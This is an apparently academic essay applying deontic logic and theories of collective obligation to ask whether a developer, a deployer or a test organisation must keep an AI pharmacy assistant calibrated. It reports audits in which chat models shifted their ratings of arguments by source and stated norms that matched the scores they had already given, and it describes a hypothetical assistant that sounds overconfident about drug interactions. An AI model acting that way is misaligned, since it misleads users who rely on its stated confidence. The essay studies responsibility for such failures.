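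The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi distinguishes reasons that bear on whether a claim is true from reasons that bear on whether it would be good to believe it. Chrisman uses this distinction to explain why nobody can believe something just to collect a reward. Training can reward a model for sounding sure, which has no bearing on whether its answer is true. But the finished model may still change its answer when a user pastes in a leaflet about blood thinners, which does bear on whether the answer is true. This looks like a response to evidence, though it doesn't prove that the model recognises a norm about evidence.

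There is also some evidence that the norms a model states may not be guiding it. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes an audit in which chat models rated the same political argument attributed to different sources. In one conversation, the ratings stayed the same across sources, and the model then wrote that an argument's strength shouldn't depend on who makes it. In another, the ratings varied by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model then wrote that considering the source is important. The model may have fitted the norm to the scores it had already given, but we can't tell from the logs.

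The audit used models that developers have since replaced, but Loi also reports a preregistered study that included newer ones, in which GPT-6 Sol gave a national-security argument an average of 0.36 when it was attributed to the activist group CODEPINK and 0.64 when it was attributed to the College Republicans. For a civil-rights argument, the two names made almost no difference. Loi stresses that paying attention to sources can be reasonable, so these numbers don't show that the model broke a norm, but it is a problem that nobody has stated which norm it should follow.

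Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, makes a more modest claim than Sarma. He lists conditions that he thinks humans meet and current AI systems don't, including acting intentionally, understanding norms, answering for their actions and bearing the consequences. We can judge the last two without settling what happens inside a model. When the assistant gives dangerous advice, the customer can't make it pay for her hospital stay. The laboratory or the chain would have to retrain it or switch it off, and would bear the cost. For now, this is a better reason than Sarma's for denying that the assistant has the duty.

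### Constitutions and specifications

Developers write documents about how their models should behave, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec (short for "specification"). The two names suggest that a sentence such as "the model should be honest" could be read either as a value for the model to hold, like one in a code of ethics for doctors, or as a specification for the company to meet, like the width of a doorway on an architect's drawing.

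We can't tell who has the duty from wording alone. Loi wants developers to adopt explicit norms for how AI systems form and express beliefs, but uses words like "belief" without assuming that the systems have mental states. Similarly, a company can write "you should be honest" to a model without showing that the model can have duties.

How the document reaches the model matters more. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, an AI system gives feedback on a model's answers using written principles, such as that the model should be honest. Sarma points out that these principles then become part of the reward. So even a principle that reads like advice to the model takes effect through training that the company designs and runs. If the model turns out to be overconfident about drugs, it has fallen short of the value, but that does not excuse the company for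 failing to meet its own specification.

### Children and parents

Chrisman holds that when a small child ought to believe something, only other people have duties as a result. A two-year-old ought to believe that the stove is dangerous, for example, but her parents have the duty to teach her this and to keep her away from the stove until she learns. Similarly, "the assistant ought to be well calibrated" is about the assistant, but it doesn't follow that the assistant has the duty.

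Future systems may be more like older children, who have duties of their own. A laboratory might then argue:

$$O_{\text{system}}(\text{answer honestly}) \;\Rightarrow\; \neg\, O_{\text{makers}}(\text{make the system honest})$$

Here *O* with a subscript means that the party named has a duty to do what is in the brackets. The inference fails for families. A twelve-year-old has a duty not to lie, and her parents still have a duty to raise her to be honest. Her duty doesn't replace theirs, because the two duties require different things.

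A laboratory has more to answer for than a parent, though, and for longer. Parents don't choose their child's temperament, and friends and teachers influence the child too, whereas a laboratory chooses the training data and the rewards and can test the model before any customer uses it. Parents also no longer have to correct a son who still lies at forty, partly because he can correct himself, but a released model that is overconfident about drugs will usually stay that way until somebody changes it.

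### Employers and employees

The chain is more like an employer. A pharmacist who works for it has her own duty to give honest advice, while the chain has duties to hire someone competent and not to order her to pretend to know things she doesn't. If it told her to sound sure about drug combinations she hadn't checked, and she obeyed, both would be at fault.

But the pharmacist accepted her duties when she took the job. She can refuse a bad instruction or resign, and she risks her licence if she obeys. The assistant never accepted any duties and has no licence to lose, and whether it refuses an instruction depends largely on how the laboratory trained it. An employee's conscience may stop an employer's bad order from being carried out, but the pharmacy chain can't count on its assistant to do the same.

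The best case for the laboratory's inference also comes from employment. If the chain trained and supervised the pharmacist properly, and she lied to a customer out of spite, most people would blame only her. But the chain still had duties, and it fulfilled them. The inference seems plausible here because it is easy to confuse having a duty with deserving blame.

But handing over a task can change what someone has to do. A shop owner who hires a qualified electrician doesn't have to check every wire, but does have to choose the electrician carefully and act on signs of bad work. This works because the electrician understands the job and has to answer for it. If an AI system could do both, its makers might no longer have to check its answers about medicines so closely. They would still have to make sure it was competent before giving it the job, which in the pharmacy case means testing it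 on drug interactions.

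## Every party, some party or all together

If the assistant can't have a duty to be well calibrated, some or all of the parties around it must have a duty to make it so. "Someone must make the assistant well calibrated" doesn't specify which parties, so each can interpret it in whatever way requires the least of them.

### Four readings

Let $K$ stand for "the assistant is well calibrated on drug interactions". Let $[i]K$ mean that party $i$ sees to it that $K$, so that $i$'s choice guarantees $K$ whatever the others do. Let $O_iK$ mean that party $i$ ought to see to it that $K$. An $O$ without a subscript now means "it ought to be that". The sentence then has at least four readings:

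| Reading | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Every party ought to see to it that $K$ | $\forall i\, O_iK$ |
| Existential | There is a particular party that ought to see to it that $K$ | $\exists i\, O_iK$ |
| Unassigned | It ought to be that some party or other sees to it that $K$ | $O(\exists i\,[i]K)$ |
| Joint | The parties, as a group $G$, ought to see to it that $K$ | $O_GK$ |

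The existential and unassigned readings are easy to confuse. Suppose three people share a flat and someone ought to take out the rubbish. If a rota gives Anna the job this week, a particular person has the duty, and Anna has failed if the bins stay full. Without a rota, it may still be true that somebody ought to take out the rubbish, but it is nobody's job. In the symbols, "there is a party" comes before the "ought" in the existential reading and after it in the unassigned one.

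The universal reading is itself ambiguous. "Every runner in the relay team must win this race" can't sensibly mean that each runner must secure victory alone. It means that each must run their own leg well. If $P_i$ stands for "party $i$ does its part", the two versions are:

$$\text{Secure the result: } \forall i\, O_iK \qquad\qquad \text{Do one's part: } \forall i\, O_iP_i$$

A duty to do one's part doesn't imply a duty to ensure the result, since a relay runner can run a perfect leg and still lose because a teammate drops the baton.

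### Systems and situations

The claim "AI systems ought to be honest" also doesn't specify how many systems it covers, or in how many situations. It could mean that every system ought to be honest, or only that some honest systems ought to exist for people who want them. The criminals' chatbot violates the first demand but not the second. Similarly, the claim could require a system to be honest in every conversation, or only in some, such as those where a user asks a sincere question.

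These choices don't settle which parties have the duty. Someone could demand that every system be honest in every conversation and still think that only one party per system has to do anything about it. The order of the words also matters here. Let $H_s$ stand for "system $s$ is honest":

$$\forall s\, \exists i\, O_iH_s \qquad\qquad \exists i\, \forall s\, O_iH_s$$

The left-hand formula means that every system has a responsible party, possibly a different one for each system. The right-hand formula means that a single party is responsible for all systems, as a world regulator might be. The right-hand formula implies the left-hand one, but not vice versa. To isolate the question of which parties are responsible, the rest of the discussion covers one system, the pharmacy assistant, and one population of questions, those about drug interactions.

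### The logic of seeing to it

Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu developed a logic for sentences of the form "this agent sees to it that such-and-such", abbreviated to "stit". Horty (2001) used it in *Agency and deontic logic* to study what agents ought to do.

Tamminga and Hindriks (2019), in *The irreducibility of collective obligations*, use a simplified version that covers groups. Each party has a list of choices. An outcome consists of one choice by each party, and a moral code sorts the outcomes into ideal ones and the rest. If $a_G$ stands for what the members of $G$ choose in outcome $a$, then:

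$$[G]K \text{ is true at } a \iff K \text{ is true at every outcome } a' \text{ with } a'_G = a_G$$

We hold the group's choices fixed, vary everyone else's, and check whether $K$ is still true. By this test, a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody hasn't seen to it that nobody got hurt, because another car could have been crossing.

### Defining "ought to do" by "ought to be"

The logic makes it possible to state a tempting proposal, which philosophers often credit to Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm. On this proposal, what an agent ought to do is just what ought to be the case about the agent's acts:

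$$O_iK \;:=\; O([i]K)$$

On this approach, "the laboratory ought to test its model" would mean "it ought to be that the laboratory tests its model", and the two sound alike. Something ought to be the case if it is true in every ideal outcome.

The proposal distinguishes $O(K)$ from $O_iK$. *Session 10*, a set of course notes on this logic, gives the example of Albert, who may win a medal. It may be that Albert ought to win, because he wins in the best outcome. But he can't guarantee a win, so it isn't true that he ought to see to it that he wins. He ought to see to it that he performs as well as he can.

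If we accept the proposal, the four readings line up from strongest to weakest, provided there is at least one party and $G$ contains all of them:

$$\forall i\, O([i]K) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\, O([i]K) \;\Rightarrow\; O(\exists i\,[i]K) \;\Rightarrow\; O([G]K)$$

If every party ought to see to it that $K$, then some particular party ought to. If the laboratory sees to it in every ideal outcome, then somebody or other does so in every ideal outcome. If one member's choice guarantees $K$, then the whole group's choices do too, even if the other members do nothing useful. Tamminga and Hindriks admit that this last step can seem awkward, since we might want "the group did it" to mean that every member helped.

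None of the arrows can be reversed:

- *Existential without universal.* Only the laboratory can change how confident the assistant sounds, and the chain merely displays the answers. The laboratory ought to see to it that the assistant is calibrated, but the chain can't have that duty.
- *Unassigned without existential.* Either the laboratory or the chain could fix the problem alone, and it doesn't matter which. Somebody fixes it in every ideal outcome, but it isn't always the same party.
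- *Joint without unassigned.* The assistant becomes calibrated only if the laboratory and the chain both act. They see to it together in the ideal outcome, but neither sees to it alone.

### The gambling objection

Horty rejected the proposal because of an example. *Agency and Deontic Logic*, Bartha's (2002) review of Horty's book, calls it simple but completely convincing. You have five dollars and can bet it on a coin toss. If you win, you have ten dollars, and if you lose, you have nothing. The best outcome is the one in which you bet and win. Since you bet in that outcome, it ought to be that you bet, and the proposal implies that you ought to bet. But most people would say that you have no such duty, since you might lose. The proposal would imply the same duty even if your chance of winning were one in a million.

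Bartha points out that the example works only if we count your money and ignore the bookmaker's. Your gain is the bookmaker's loss, so if both count equally, all the outcomes are equally good. He suggests replacing the bet with a decision about research that could bring everybody cheap energy or cause a nuclear disaster.

A laboratory can face a similar choice. Suppose a cautious training method always removes some of a model's overconfidence, while an experimental method removes all of it if it works but makes the model much worse if it fails. The best outcome is that the experimental method works, so on the Meinong–Chisholm proposal, the laboratory ought to try that method on the model its customers use.

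Horty's alternative relies on dominance, an idea from decision theory. One choice dominates another if it does at least as well whatever happens outside the agent's control, and better in at least one case. Roughly, an agent ought to see to it that $K$ if every choice that fails to guarantee $K$ is dominated by one that does guarantee it. Betting doesn't dominate keeping the money, because the bettor does worse when the coin lands the wrong way. The experimental method doesn't dominate the cautious one either, so the laboratory has no duty to experiment.

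But it has no duty to be cautious either, even if the experiment fails ninety-nine times in a hundred. Bartha notes that Horty's framework can't represent probabilities. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds them, so what an agent ought to do can depend on which choices have the highest expected value given the agent's beliefs.

Without the Meinong–Chisholm definition, the universal reading still implies the existential one, but the existential reading no longer implies the unassigned one. Suppose the laboratory can calibrate the assistant alone. The test organisation and the chain can also do it, but only together, if the first publishes the model's error rates on drug questions and the second uses them to correct the assistant's stated confidence. Fixing the model guarantees calibration and leaving it alone doesn't, so on Horty's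 account the laboratory ought to fix it. But the unassigned reading, that it ought to be the case that some single party calibrates the assistant, is false, because things would be equally good if the other two did it together.

### Two models

Whether a particular party has a duty depends on how the parties' contributions combine. Suppose that the only relevant parties are a developer (the laboratory) and a deployer (the pharmacy chain), and that each either does its part or doesn't. The outcome is ideal if the assistant is calibrated and not otherwise. The last column covers a variant of the second model:

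| Laboratory | Chain | Calibrated if it takes both? | Calibrated if either is enough? | Calibrated if it takes exactly one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does its part | Does its part | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does its part | Doesn't | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't | Does its part | No | Yes | Yes |
| Doesn't | Doesn't | No | No | No |

A model may recognise how unsure it is about drug interactions only if the laboratory trains it to, and may express that doubt only if the pharmacy chain using it stops instructing it to sound confident. Neither party can then guarantee calibration alone, so neither could meet a demand that each party ensure it.

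The two parties can secure it together, though. Tamminga and Hindriks say that a group ought to see to something if all of the group's best joint choices guarantee it. The only best joint choice here is for both parties to act, so:

$$O_GK, \quad \text{but neither } O_{\text{lab}}K \text{ nor } O_{\text{chain}}K$$

"The laboratory and the chain ought to see to it" can be true of the two together without being true of either alone, just as two people can move a piano upstairs together without either of them moving it alone. This looks paradoxical only if we read the sentence as two statements, one about the laboratory and one about the chain.

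Each party also still has a duty to do its part. If the chain does its part, the laboratory does better by acting, and if the chain doesn't, the laboratory loses nothing by acting. Acting therefore dominates not acting for the laboratory, and the same reasoning applies to the chain.

But this argument assumes that wasted effort is harmless. Suppose a model trained to express doubt gives garbled answers when instructed to sound confident. Suppose also that the outcome is worth 10 if both the laboratory and the chain act, 0 if neither does, and −1 if only one does. Acting now improves the outcome if the other party also acts and worsens it if the other doesn't, so neither choice dominates. The argument therefore no longer shows that either party has an individual duty to act. They still have a joint duty, because 10 is the best outcome they can achieve together.

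Tamminga and Hindriks consider only duties that hold at the same moment, but the laboratory usually finishes a model before the chain writes its instructions. Once the laboratory has done its part, the chain alone can see to it that the assistant is calibrated, and on the dominance account it ought to. If the laboratory has released a model that can't recognise its own uncertainty, the chain can't see to it, however carefully it writes its instructions.

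Now suppose the laboratory can make the model's stated confidence accurate whatever instructions the model receives. Suppose also that the chain can replace that stated confidence with the share of drug questions the assistant got right in the chain's own tests. Either party can then ensure on its own that the assistant is calibrated.

The two accounts of "ought" differ on this case. On the Meinong–Chisholm definition, neither party has an individual duty, because the laboratory does nothing in some ideal outcomes and the chain does nothing in others. On the dominance account, both have one, because either party can guarantee calibration by acting, while not acting leaves the result to the other. The universal reading is therefore true on the dominance account, where what each party should do doesn't depend on relying on the other.

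If one party has the duty and fulfils it, the assistant is calibrated, so the existential reading is enough. Under the universal reading, two companies do a job that one of them could do, though the extra work is sometimes worth it. If each party's fix fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, both fail only one time in a hundred. A pharmacy may want that protection for drug interactions but not for opening hours.

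Tamminga and Hindriks use this kind of case to show that a party's duty need not be a duty of the group. On the dominance account, the laboratory ought to do its part, but the group has no duty to ensure that the laboratory does it, because the chain could act instead. But if the laboratory ought to see to something, no group that includes the laboratory ought to see to the opposite.

Sometimes exactly one party should make a correction, because making it twice can also be harmful. Suppose the assistant says it is 90% sure and is right 70% of the time. The laboratory retrains the model to state a confidence twenty points lower. The chain, unaware of this, programs its website to subtract twenty points from whatever confidence the model states. Either correction alone would have worked, but with both, the assistant says it is 50% sure and is still right 70% of the time, so it is underconfident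 by twenty points.

In this model, neither party can guarantee calibration on its own, and neither has a choice that is best whatever the other does. The laboratory should make the correction if the chain won't, and leave it alone if the chain will. The two have a joint duty to ensure that exactly one of them acts, but the logic doesn't determine what either should do. Demanding that every party fix the overconfident assistant would be asking for the same mistake the two companies made.

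### Which readings ask for the impossible

The principle that "ought" implies "can" rules out some of these duties, but which ones depends on what "can" means. *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (van Berkel and Lyon, 2021) distinguishes ten versions of the principle. In the weakest, "can" hardly concerns the agent, in the sense that a lunar eclipse is possible even though nobody can bring one about. In the strongest, agents have duties only about things they fully control.

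Five of the versions are especially useful here. $\Diamond$ means "it is currently possible that", and the last two columns show whether a single party meets the condition in each of the first two models:

| What "can" requires | In symbols | If it takes both | If either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual possibility | $\Diamond K$ | Yes | Yes |
| Opportunity | $\Diamond K \wedge \Diamond\neg K$ | Yes | Yes |
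| Ability | $\Diamond[i]K$ | No | Yes |
| Ability and opportunity | $\Diamond[i]K \wedge \Diamond K \wedge \Diamond\neg K$ | No | Yes |
| Control | $\Diamond[i]K \wedge \Diamond[i]\neg K$ | No | No |

When calibration takes both parties, the demand that each secure the result meets only the conditions that don't mention the agent's own choices. Those conditions are too weak to show that a duty is fair, since they would also let us require the chain's cleaners to calibrate the assistant. Horty's logic implies the condition that an agent must be able to secure what it is required to secure, which rules out the demand on each party.

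Control, by contrast, is too strict a condition for having a duty. When either the laboratory or the chain alone can make the assistant calibrated, the laboratory can guarantee that the assistant is calibrated but can't guarantee that it isn't, because the chain might fix it. The laboratory therefore lacks control, and if duties required control, it would have no duty just because somebody else could also help. That is an odd reason to excuse it, and it would also excuse anyone who could rescue a drowning child while another swimmer stood nearby.

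The two parties together meet all five conditions in both models. They can jointly guarantee that the assistant is calibrated, and can also jointly guarantee that it isn't. So the joint reading never requires the impossible here, whichever version of the principle we choose. Van Berkel and Lyon don't choose one, but they show that some versions imply others. For example, if "ought" implies ability, it also implies actual possibility.

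They also discuss a weaker, normative version, on which an agent who ought to do something *ought* to be able to do it. On this view, the chain might still have a duty to calibrate the assistant even though it can't do so alone, and somebody might have had a duty to give it the means, such as the model's error rates on drug questions.

An agent may also have a choice that would guarantee the result without knowing which choice it is. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, discuss a puzzle of Horty's in which an agent can bet on which side of a hidden coin is up. A correct bet wins ten euros, and a wrong bet or no bet wins nothing. One of the bets is sure to win, so in Horty's earlier logic the agent knows that it ought to win, but this knowledge is useless because the agent doesn't know which bet to make. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore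 add a second, subjective "ought" that covers only what agents can knowingly do. A laboratory may be in the same position as the bettor if it has two retraining methods and knows that one will work without knowing which.

### From the group's duty to each party's

A joint duty is of little use until somebody knows how to act on it. Schulz (2023) gives the example of a student climate society with a duty to organise a protest. That duty alone doesn't determine who should book the speakers and who should print the leaflets.

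Cholvy and Garion (2003), in *Deriving Individual Obligations from Collective Obligations*, derive individual duties from what a group's members can do and what they commit to doing. They start with a mother who tells her boys to set the table without saying whether one or all of them should do it. In their main example, Alice, Tom and John have a joint duty to write a financial proposal and a scientific proposal. Alice and Tom can each write the financial one, but only John can write the scientific one.

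The derivation first assigns each task to the members who can do it. The scientific proposal falls to John, and the financial proposal to Alice and Tom as a pair. A member of the pair then gets an individual duty by making a commitment. If Alice commits to writing the financial proposal, she owes it to the pair to do so, but Tom has no individual duty to write it because he has made no commitment.

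This fits the two models well. When calibration requires both parties, each is in John's position, because nobody else can do its part. The laboratory must train the model and the chain must change the instruction, whether or not they volunteer. When either party could achieve it alone, they are in Alice and Tom's position, and the duty stays with the pair until one of them takes it on. The account's weakness is that a company can avoid an individual duty by never committing itself to anything. That may be acceptable when boys set a table, but it gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

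Tamminga and Hindriks replace commitments with a plan that the members adopt together. Each member then has a "member obligation" to do what the plan assigns to it, which can differ from what it ought to do individually. Suppose Angela could save a drowning man by swimming to him, and Bob could save him with a boat. If they agree that Bob will take the boat, Angela does her duty as a member by staying on the beach, although she would have had a duty to swim if she had been acting alone. Similarly, once the laboratory and the chain agree that the laboratory will fix the assistant, the chain can leave the stated confidence as it is.

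A plan that allows several joint actions can fail even when everyone follows it. Suppose Angela and Bob can save the man only if they both swim or both take the boat, and they agree to "swim or take the boat". Angela swims, Bob takes the boat, and the man drowns. A reliable plan has to be *closed*, which means that any combination of the individual actions it allows is also a joint action it allows. "One of us will lower the assistant's confidence by twenty points" is not closed. It allows each company either to make the correction or to leave it alone, so both can follow it and still end up with a miscalibrated assistant. "The laboratory will lower it and the chain won't" is closed.

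The relevant group can also be hard to identify. In another of Tamminga and Hindriks's examples, Angela and Bob can save the man by swimming, while Bob and Charlotte can save him with the boat. As a pair, Angela and Bob ought to swim, but Bob and Charlotte ought not to. Bob can't do both, and the three as a group have no duty to choose one method over the other, so they need a plan for whom Bob will join. A pharmacy chain could be in Bob's position if the laboratory proposed one way of stating confidence and the test organisation proposed another.

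Philosophers disagree about whether talk of groups is just a way of talking about individuals. Individualists can point out that member obligations belong to individuals. Tamminga and Hindriks reply that these obligations depend on the group's duty, because members work out what to do by asking what would count as success for the group. Wringe likewise holds that group duties can explain individual ones without being reducible to them. This seems right when calibration requires both parties, since without the group's goal it is hard to explain why training and instructions should fit together.

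A more practical objection is that the laboratory, the chain and the test organisation are not a team, and may never have spoken to each other. Tamminga and Hindriks count any random collection of individuals as a group. *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents* (2020), a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Collective Responsibility*, grants that collective duties can seem problematic when the group isn't itself a moral agent. But companies that buy and sell the same model have contracts and support staff, so they can form a plan much more easily than strangers on a beach. Schwenkenbecher's *What Collective Obligations Mean for Individual Agents* (2021) holds that agents with a joint duty also have individual duties to establish and promote the common effort. The first such duty for the laboratory and the chain is probably to find out what the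 other is doing.

### When the group fails

If the assistant stays miscalibrated, somebody may want to know who is to blame. Grossi and colleagues use the question "Who gets the blame?" as the subtitle of *Collective obligations and agents* (2004).

Cholvy and Garion assign responsibility at three levels. If nobody writes the financial proposal, the person who gave the group its task can hold all three members responsible. The group can hold Alice and Tom responsible, because only they could have written it. The pair can hold Alice responsible, because she said she would do it. Similarly, in the pharmacy case, a customer might complain about the companies as a group, while the companies argue among themselves about which one had promised to check the drug answers.

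Alice can also be at fault when the group succeeds. If she breaks her promise and Tom writes the proposal instead, the group fulfills its joint duty, but she doesn't fulfill hers. So a laboratory that promised a calibrated model and didn't deliver one has failed in its duty, even if others in the chain corrected the model's confidence in time.

Tamminga and Hindriks focus on the group's plan. If the plan was closed and the group still failed, at least one member didn't do what it required. If the plan wasn't closed, every member may have followed it, and the fault lies in adopting a bad plan. Finding a member who broke a bad plan doesn't settle where the fault lies, because the group might have failed even if that member had followed it.

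Often there is no plan. Tamminga and Hindriks cite Virginia Held's 1970 example of bystanders in a subway car who watch someone being strangled. Held argued that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to decide what to do. By that standard, the laboratory and the chain can't excuse themselves by saying nobody divided up the work. Either company might reply that planning would have been pointless because the other would never have cooperated. *Distributing Collective Obligation* argues that it isn't enough for members to reasonably believe that others won't do their part, and that we also need to know what members should do if the others really won't. If the chain refuses to drop its instruction, for example, the laboratory might still be able to warn customers.

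People who fail in a duty aren't always to blame, because they may have an excuse. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen use an example inspired by the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetist relies on a chart that wrongly records that her patient hasn't eaten for hours, and the anaesthetic kills him. She caused his death, but she acted on a justified belief, so it seems wrong to blame her. A pharmacy chain that relied on a laboratory's false report about its model's calibration could offer the same excuse, unless its customers had already been complaining.

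Some researchers try to measure each party's share of the blame. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) considers fishermen who together exhaust a fishery. As a group they are almost fully blameworthy, because together they could have prevented it, but the paper leaves open how to divide the blame among them. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) divides it using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. A party's share is how much it adds to the group's power to prevent the harm, averaged over every order in which the parties could join the group one at a time.

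In a simplified version where a group either can prevent the harm or can't, the laboratory and the chain each get half the blame if calibration takes both of them. They also get half each if either is enough. The shares become unequal in the earlier case where the laboratory could fix the assistant alone, or the chain and the test organisation could fix it together. Three parties can join in six orders. The laboratory is the one who makes prevention possible in four of them, and the chain and the test organisation in one each:

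$$\text{laboratory } \tfrac{4}{6}, \qquad \text{chain } \tfrac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{test organisation } \tfrac{1}{6}$$

These numbers depend only on what the parties could have done, not on what they knew or had promised. It is also doubtful that blame should always add up to a fixed total. If two strong swimmers watch a child drown, and either could have saved her, most people would blame each of them fully rather than split the blame between them. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* itself cites a 1968 argument by the philosopher David Cooper that collective responsibility can't always be divided among a group's members.

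## Grounds for giving the duty to one party

Dividing up the blame afterwards doesn't help the customer on blood thinners, who needed somebody to check the assistant before she used it. If checking is nobody's job, the laboratory budgets nothing for drug questions, the pharmacy chain assumes the laboratory has tested them, and the test organisation has no reason to add them to its ranking. A pharmacist who spots a wrong answer doesn't know where to report it. Somebody still ought to make the assistant well calibrated, but to conclude that a particular party has that duty, we need a reason for choosing that party.

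### Claims that nobody has to meet

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since the 1990s that a claim to a good or service is incomplete until somebody specifies who must provide it. She contrasts such claims with liberties, such as the right not to be assaulted, which everyone has a duty to respect. A victim of assault knows that her attacker has wronged her, even in a country without courts. But if everyone has a right to food and none reaches a village, the villagers can't say who has wronged them unless an institution has already given someone the job of delivering it.

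The customer has claims of both kinds. Her claim not to be deceived is close to a liberty, since people can usually respect it simply by not deceiving her. If the chain instructed the assistant to hide its uncertainty, she can accuse the chain. Her claim to a well-calibrated assistant is more like the claim to food, because someone has to test and correct the assistant. Until someone has that job, she can't say which company failed her, even if the assistant clearly did.

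Philosophers call O'Neill's argument the claimability objection, and most of the debate about it concerns human rights. Tomalty (2020), in *The force of the claimability objection to the human right to subsistence*, discusses the replies that a right can exist before anyone can claim it from somebody in particular, and that people can already claim this one. Tomalty thinks neither reply works for the right to subsistence as philosophers usually understand it, and defends a "practical" interpretation of the right instead. Another reply, which goes back to the economist Amartya Sen, is that anyone able to help must give the claim at least reasonable consideration. Rettig (2022), in *Defending the "claimability objection" from non-conventional arguments*, sides with O'Neill against such replies.

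Sen's reply would achieve little in the pharmacy case, because the laboratory could give the drug questions reasonable consideration, decide that its engineers had more urgent work, and still have done its duty. A more useful reply is that an incomplete claim can be a good reason to assign the missing duty. The villagers' hunger is a reason to give someone the job of bringing food, and the danger to customers is a reason to give someone the job of checking the assistant. O'Neill could accept this, since she objects to announcing rights without assigning the duties.

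### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute to a government's decisions in many ways, so it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the results. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Her examples included the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s after mistakes by many people. She also described habits that make accountability harder, such as treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and claiming ownership of software while refusing liability for it.

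AI adds its own difficulties. Hopkins and colleagues point out that one system's output often becomes another system's input or training data, and that different inputs can lead to the same output, so it is hard to trace a bad answer to its source. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give three reasons why the business at the end of the chain may not know about a risk it is supposed to manage. Its suppliers may keep what they know confidential, or they may not realise they have created a risk. The risk may also arise only when components interact, for example when a model that gives unreliable answers about drug interactions is instructed to sound confident.

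Better records would show who did what, but even with perfect records, each contribution may be too small or too innocent to make anyone responsible for the outcome. Assigning the duty in advance helps with both problems. For example, many people handle swabs during an operation, so hospitals give particular nurses the job of counting them. If a swab goes missing, the hospital can ask why the count was wrong without first working out who left it in the patient.

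### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible for what a learning machine does. We normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. If its behaviour depends on what it has learned, they may be unable to do either, and blaming them seems unfair. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

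The argument is about who answers for a harm after it happens, so someone could still have had a duty beforehand. A parent who can't predict which morning her son will skip school may still have to answer for his truancy, because it was her job to see that he attended. Similarly, nobody at the laboratory could have predicted what the assistant would tell this customer, but the laboratory could have had a duty to test the assistant on drug questions before release. If it skipped the tests, we can hold it responsible for skipping them.

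This reply works especially well for calibration. An insurer can't predict which houses will burn down, but it can estimate how many will, and that is enough to set a premium. Likewise, a laboratory can estimate how often a model's "90% sure" answers about drug interactions are right, even if it can't predict whether any single answer will be. Since calibration concerns frequencies, a company can't excuse a miscalibrated system just by showing that each mistake came as a surprise.

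The reply is less convincing when the frequencies change. Reed and colleagues discuss AI agents, which choose their own means to a goal and act without approval at each step. An agent's behaviour can drift as it interacts with the world, so a test done before release may be a poor guide to its behaviour a month later. Reed and colleagues think it may become increasingly unworkable to base responsibility on what humans can foresee. A duty to keep testing would reduce this problem, but a company could do everything its duties required and a customer could still be harmed. There may then be nobody to blame, and it would still be unsettled who should pay for her treatment.

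### Causing the problem

Miller (2001), in *Distributing Responsibilities*, asked how to choose who must put a bad situation right when several parties could. He called the special obligation to do so "remedial responsibility". Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, takes from his later work a list of connections that can single someone out: causing the situation, having it count as the result of one's agency, being to blame for it, being able to remedy it, benefiting from it, and having a relationship with the victim. For AI systems, we should add control, knowledge and the cost of prevention.

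Causal contribution is the most familiar ground. Collins suggests that someone who injures a mountaineer may be the right person to help him down, as recompense. In the pharmacy case, this ground may apply to all three parties, since the laboratory's training, the chain's instruction and the test organisation's ranking could each have contributed to the false confidence.

Causal contribution picks out too many parties, including the people who wrote the outdated health pages in the training data, and nobody thinks they should calibrate the assistant. Collins gives less weight to a cause that did harm only in combination with unlikely circumstances, such as slippery rocks and worn shoes. That would excuse the writers of the health pages, but probably not the pharmacy chain, since customers are quite likely to ask a pharmacy about painkillers.

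The party that caused a fault may also be unable to repair it. If the ranking encouraged overconfidence, the test organisation can change the ranking, but not a model that the laboratory has already trained. Having caused the fault gives the test organisation a reason to stop contributing to the problem and perhaps to compensate people, but somebody else has to repair the model.

### Control and knowledge

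Giving the duty to whoever has control means that no party is asked to do something it cannot do. The laboratory controls the training, the chain controls its instruction to the assistant and which questions the assistant may answer, and the test organisation controls how it scores answers. The duty is then divided as control already is. The division is clearest for the instruction to sound confident, which only the chain can withdraw.

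Assigning duties to whoever currently has control works badly when a company can give up control on purpose. A laboratory that publishes its model for anyone to download can no longer withdraw or correct the copies. If duties followed present control, publishing would end the laboratory's duties to everyone who uses those copies. It makes more sense to base its duties on the control it had when it decided to publish.

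Control is also of little use to a party that doesn't know what needs changing. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who hold that we can coherently hold a party accountable only if it has both knowledge and control. In AI, knowledge and control often belong to different parties. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations but not how others will use the models. The businesses that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable. Those that use it know their own purposes best, but may not know about faults that developers have already found. The pharmacy chain adapts and uses the model, so it knows that people on blood thinners will ask about painkillers, while the laboratory may know that the model is overconfident about rare drug combinations.

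Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* why this division is hard to avoid with general-purpose models. The developer of a tenant-screening system knows its purpose from the start. But the developers of a general-purpose model may not know how others will later refine it or for what purpose, and those others can refine it without knowing how the developers built it.

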